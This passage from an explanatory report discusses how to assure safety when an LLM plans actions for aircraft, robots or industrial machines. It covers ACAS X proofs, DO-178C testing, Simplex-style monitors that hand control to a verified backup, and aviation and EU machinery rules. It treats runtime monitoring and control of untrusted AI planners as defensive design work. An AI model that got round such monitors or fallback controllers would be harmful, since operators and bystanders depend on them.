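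The 2016 comparison took about 8 days on 480 processor cores, but the paper describes it as a thorough test, not a verification. ACAS X interpolates between the points at the corners of each cell, so an advisory can be the best choice in the middle of a cell even if it is not the best at any corner.

### From requirements to tested code

The proof and the comparison concern the design. To show that the computer in the aircraft carries out that design correctly, developers of avionics software usually follow DO-178C, a standard that the US organisation RTCA published in 2011. It has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could cause a catastrophe, to E, for software that has no effect on safety.

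Under DO-178C, developers trace each requirement down to more detailed requirements, to the code and to the tests. They also trace the code back to the requirements, so that the aircraft doesn't carry code that no requirement calls for. They write the tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code's structure the tests exercised. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, every decision must also come out both true and false. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition within a decision can change the result by itself.

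Take an alarm that sounds if an aircraft is near and is either converging or not transmitting its position. The three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for level A:

| Test | Near | Converging | Not transmitting | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the value of "near", tests 1 and 3 only in "converging", and tests 3 and 4 only in "not transmitting". The alarm result differs within each pair.

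Separate organisations write the ACAS X specification and its implementations, so ACAS X needs evidence that an implementation matches the specification. *Semi-automated Test Case Generation for ACAS X Implementation Validation* (2019) presents a tool that helps generate cases for a shared test suite, which forms part of that evidence.

Structural coverage is much less informative when the important decisions are in data. Jeannin and colleagues call tests with one case per program path "hopelessly insufficient" for ACAS X, because most of its crucial decisions come from interpolating table entries. The problem is worse with an LLM, because the code that runs it is a short series of calculations, and most of it executes for every prompt. A few prompts could cover nearly every statement without showing whether the plans are any good. Tracing requirements also fails, because no requirement corresponds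 to a particular weight among billions.

To control changes, DO-178C also requires developers to record each version, work out what a change affects and verify those parts again. Proofs can support this process. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* replaces the definition of the safe region in the ACAS X theorem with another form and derives the safety of the new version from that of the old one, without restarting the proof.

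### The comparison, link by link

The six links between an instruction and its measured result show where an LLM planner differs from this conventional case.

| Link | Evidence for ACAS X | Can an LLM planner supply it? | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Engineers set the purpose at the design stage | No, users can ask for anything | A limited range of tasks, or a question back to the user |
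| Formula | One definition of a near collision for every flight | Only for permanent rules | Expert review or a measured error rate |
| Model of the world | Equations of motion with stated limits | Partly; the objects change with the scene | Monitors that test the assumptions |
| Plan | A fixed table that researchers can check in advance | No, each call can produce a new plan | A verifier that checks every plan |
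| Motion | Known performance of the aircraft and its controls | Yes, within the tested range | Nothing; the evidence carries over |
| Measured result | Sensors that measure position and speed | Partly; recognising objects is harder | Independent sensors and a safe fallback |

A 20-word instruction to a language model, drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 words, has 10⁶⁰ possible forms. Most are nonsense, but no computer could go through even the sensible ones the way Jeannin and colleagues went through the ACAS X table. Testing a sample is also less informative than for ACAS X, where nearby points usually describe similar encounters. Instructions that differ by one word can require opposite plans, as with "unload the truck before it moves" and "unload the truck after it moves".

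Another advantage of conventional collision avoidance is that many experts have examined its definition of a near collision over the years and would probably have found any mistake. A new formula written for a single delivery may have one reviewer or none, and translation errors are common enough to matter. Permanent rules written by experts, like those suggested for RoboGuard, would recover part of this advantage.

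Repeatability alone would not solve much, although variation between calls is often described as the main obstacle. With a fixed model and fixed settings, an engineer can get the same plan for the same prompt, but still would not know the plan for a slightly different prompt. A verifier deals with both problems because it checks the plan that the machine is about to use.

Supplier updates conflict with controlled changes. A company that rents access to an LLM may have to move to a new version when the supplier retires the old one, and it can't inspect what has changed. How much this matters depends on the model's job. If the LLM is the planner, as in SafePilot, the guarantee still holds after a change of model, but the success rate and planning time have to be measured again. ConformalNL2LTL uses the LLM as a translator, and a new model would invalidate its 99% figure because the researchers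 calibrated it on the answers of particular models. They could reuse their reference formulas but would have to run the new model on all of them. A company can avoid surprise updates by running an open-weight model on its own computer.

The evidence for low-level controllers, such as brake tests and stability proofs, still applies almost unchanged when a language model chooses the destination, provided that commands stay within the range engineers tested. Ordinary software should therefore reject a target speed outside that range, or a rapid series of mode changes that nobody tried.

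### Assumptions that papers leave out

Jeannin and colleagues state that their proof assumes perfect knowledge of both aircraft. Such openness about sensing is unusual. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, examined 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and runtime assurance for cyber-physical systems. They extracted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions. Their account of how the two are related is

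(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

Here m is the model, x is the data and other material from the design stage, w is the real machine, e is its environment, and u is all four together. In words, the guarantee is true of the real machine if it is true in the model and the assumptions are true of u.

Li and colleagues sorted the assumptions into four categories, and some assumptions fell into more than one.

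| Category | Share |
|---|---|
| How engineers model the system | 53.8% |
| The environment, people, faults and outside tools | 19.0% |
| Physics, actuators, starting conditions and timing | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Safety was the most common guarantee, at 27%, but the papers rarely stated what the sensors had to detect for it to hold. They also seldom stated assumptions about neural networks, even when the system used them. These figures count only what authors wrote down, so a low share can mean that a proof doesn't need an assumption or that its authors overlooked it. For perception, an oversight is more likely, because a machine can't avoid an obstacle it hasn't detected. The survey left out research on human-machine interaction, which may explain why assumptions about human behaviour were rare.

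Li and colleagues ask researchers to state and test such conditions. As a good example, they cite a safety proof that allows only a limited number of missing measurements in any window of a given length. A monitor can check that condition while the machine runs.

An LLM planner adds the assumptions that the formula matches what the user meant, that the list of objects is complete, and that the translator is the version the engineers calibrated. The version number is easy to check automatically, and a monitor can detect some missing objects, but no program can check what the user meant without asking them.

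### A simple controller in reserve

If an assumption fails while the machine is moving, a backup has to take over. In the Simplex architecture, a monitor detects the danger and switches from an untrusted controller to a simpler, verified one. The untrusted controller can be a neural network, an LLM planner or a human operator.

*Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) extends this idea to rules about the order of events. Its backup controller has a "high assurance region", from which it can keep the machine within the rules forever. Each point in the region pairs a machine state with a monitor state, as in the road-map search.

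At every step, the assurance program gets the next few commands from the untrusted controller and simulates them. If they lead back to the high assurance region without breaking a rule, the program carries out the first command and stores the rest. If not, it uses the commands stored at the previous step to return to the region, and the backup controller takes over. The machine may therefore leave the region as long as the program has already checked a way back.

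A braking robot is a simpler example of the same check. The robot drives towards a wall at 2 metres per second and can slow down by 2 metres per second every second, so it needs 1 metre to stop. A program checks the next command every 0.1 seconds, during which the robot moves 0.2 metres. At 1.3 metres from the wall, the next step leaves 1.1 metres, so the robot may continue. Another step would leave only 0.9 metres, so the backup controller brakes instead, and the robot stops 0.1 metres from the wall.

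Abate and colleagues prove that their method keeps a machine safe forever if the model is correct, but only for rules that are broken at a definite moment. The method can't ensure that the machine reaches its goal. A backup controller that could ensure this would have to solve the original task, which would leave little need for the untrusted controller.

Some machines have no safe fallback for part of their operation. A small aeroplane can't stop in the air, and a drone can hover only as long as its battery lasts. A robot that stops on a road may be in the path of a lorry. Stopping can also be dangerous partway through a job, such as when a laboratory robot has opened a valve that it must close within a minute. Conventional systems have the same problem. The ACAS X table contains unresolvable points, which are states where no advisory is provably safe. Engineers have to keep the machine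 out of such states, so the check must happen before the machine commits to an action.

### Planner or engineering assistant

One position is that an LLM may plan for a machine as long as a verifier checks every plan. The ACAS X researchers similarly proposed comparing the table's final advisory with the proved safe regions and replacing it if it failed. The table could then be imperfect without making the advice unsafe within the model used for the proof. This reasoning also has good experimental support for LLMs. For example, Safety Chip recorded no broken rules once experts had reviewed the formulas. Checking each plan also keeps the flexibility that makes an LLM attractive as a planner.

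The weakness of this position is that a new task needs a new formula. If an LLM writes both the formula and the plan, the same mistake can appear in both. The truck framework has the same risk.

The other position is to confine LLMs to assisting engineers and to helping build parts that other software can check. Zheng and colleagues argue for this in their "Foundation Model Assurance Stack" of October 2026. Foundation models are large models, including LLMs, that people can adapt to many tasks. The stack has three pillars and a runtime layer:

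| Part | Role |
|---|---|
| Foundation models as assistants | Help to build descriptions of the world, specifications and interfaces |
| Testing | Finds failures and the conditions in which they occur |
| Verification | Proves properties of parts with a precise specification, and produces monitors |
| Runtime layer | Uses the Simplex architecture to limit what the learned components can do |

Proofs and tests can be used together. For example, a proof may establish that a robot must keep its distance when its position is uncertain, and tests can suggest how much uncertainty should trigger the brakes. Zheng and colleagues warn that a threshold derived from tests is still empirical, not a formal guarantee.

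A strong reason for their position is that engineers can inspect an assistant's output before anyone depends on it. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses an LLM to look for inputs that make a simulated machine violate a requirement. One requirement is that a car's speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. Full throttle at the first three of seven control points, and none afterwards, gives a top speed of 119.6 in that period. Full throttle throughout gives 120.2, which violates the requirement.

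For 14 of 21 such requirements, the LLM found a violation in fewer simulations on average than established tools. For six, it usually found one on the first attempt, because it can guess from names such as "throttle" and "speed" what to try. A bad guess wastes one simulation and endangers nobody. However, failing to find a violation doesn't prove that none exists.

Confining LLMs to this role gives up much of their flexibility. The two positions overlap, though, because Zheng and colleagues also let foundation models contribute to planning in the runtime layer, provided that a monitor and a verified controller can overrule them. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how far to rely on such planners today.

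How tightly to confine an LLM should depend on the machine. Letting it plan while a verifier checks its plans is reasonable for a laboratory arm that works in an enclosure, can stop safely at any time and follows permanent rules that an expert has reviewed. The case for confining the LLM is much stronger for an aircraft in flight, because the aircraft cannot stop and a late or missing plan is itself dangerous. An LLM could still draft an inspection route for a drone before take-off. A program and a person would then check the route, and conventional software would fly it.

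### Aviation rules in December 2026

Aviation authorities don't yet have a finished standard for machine learning on board aircraft. EUROCAE, which writes European aviation standards, and its US counterpart SAE International set up a joint committee on the subject in 2019. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) outlined what a new standard would need. The committee has since drafted one, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft until mid-September that year.

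In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. A separate report on reinforcement learning, which developers also use to train LLMs, is due in June 2027. Even after ED-324 is published, an applicant with an LLM planner would probably have to settle many questions with the authority case by case.

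The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is also preparing rules. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA says the proposal responds to the EU's AI Act and should later allow AI in further areas of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the general framework to each area. EASA (2026), in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, lists the first proposal and a June draft of new guidance, but not the second proposal.

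Judging by the September paper, an applicant's evidence would need to include a declared range of operation, an account of how the developers chose and labelled the training data, robustness tests, and monitoring after deployment. A company that rents an LLM can test and monitor it, but usually can't document the training data. EASA also distinguishes AI that assists people from AI that makes decisions under human oversight or with little oversight. An LLM that only suggests a route would be in a lower category than one whose plan the aircraft follows automatically.

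EASA's approach to AI tools within aviation organisations fits the argument for using LLMs as assistants. A tool needs qualification, which is a formal demonstration that it is reliable enough for its job, if people rely on its unchecked output in a safety-related activity, but it may not if someone checks its output fully and independently. This principle applies to tools on the ground, so it wouldn't by itself allow an aircraft to use an LLM planner in flight, even with a verifier checking the planner's output.

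### Functional safety and the EU Machinery Regulation

The basic functional-safety standard for industrial machines is IEC 61508, which sets requirements for electronic systems that perform safety functions. It defines four safety integrity levels, and at level 2 a continuously operating safety function must have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. The standard applies this limit to random hardware failures and requires careful development methods for software, but the limit still gives a sense of how reliable these systems must be.

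Suppose a machine receives ten instructions an hour, 1% of the formulas are wrong, and one wrong formula in a thousand causes a dangerous failure. That gives one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours, a hundred times the limit of one in a million hours. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below that limit, engineers would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure, and they might have to start again after an update to the model.

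An LLM is therefore poorly suited to the safety function itself. A designer can instead assign that function to a protective stop, a light barrier or a small verifier developed by conventional methods. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) offers guidance, but sets no requirements, on combining AI with functional safety, including by having conventional components supervise the AI.

The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, as well as such systems when a manufacturer builds them into a machine. Whether an LLM with fixed weights counts as self-evolving is open to interpretation. If conventional components perform all the safety functions, the LLM may fall outside this category,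 but the manufacturer must still assess the risks of the whole machine.

The regulation requires that control systems with self-evolving behaviour or autonomous logic not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. This would be hard to show for an LLM planner that accepts any request. A manufacturer could meet the requirement more easily by defining the permitted tasks and areas in advance and having conventional software block everything else. After sale, anyone who changes a machine's software in a way the manufacturer didn't plan can take on the manufacturer's legal duties if the change creates a new hazard that calls for extra protection. A factory that replaces the LLM in a robot would need to check for this before switching the robot back on.
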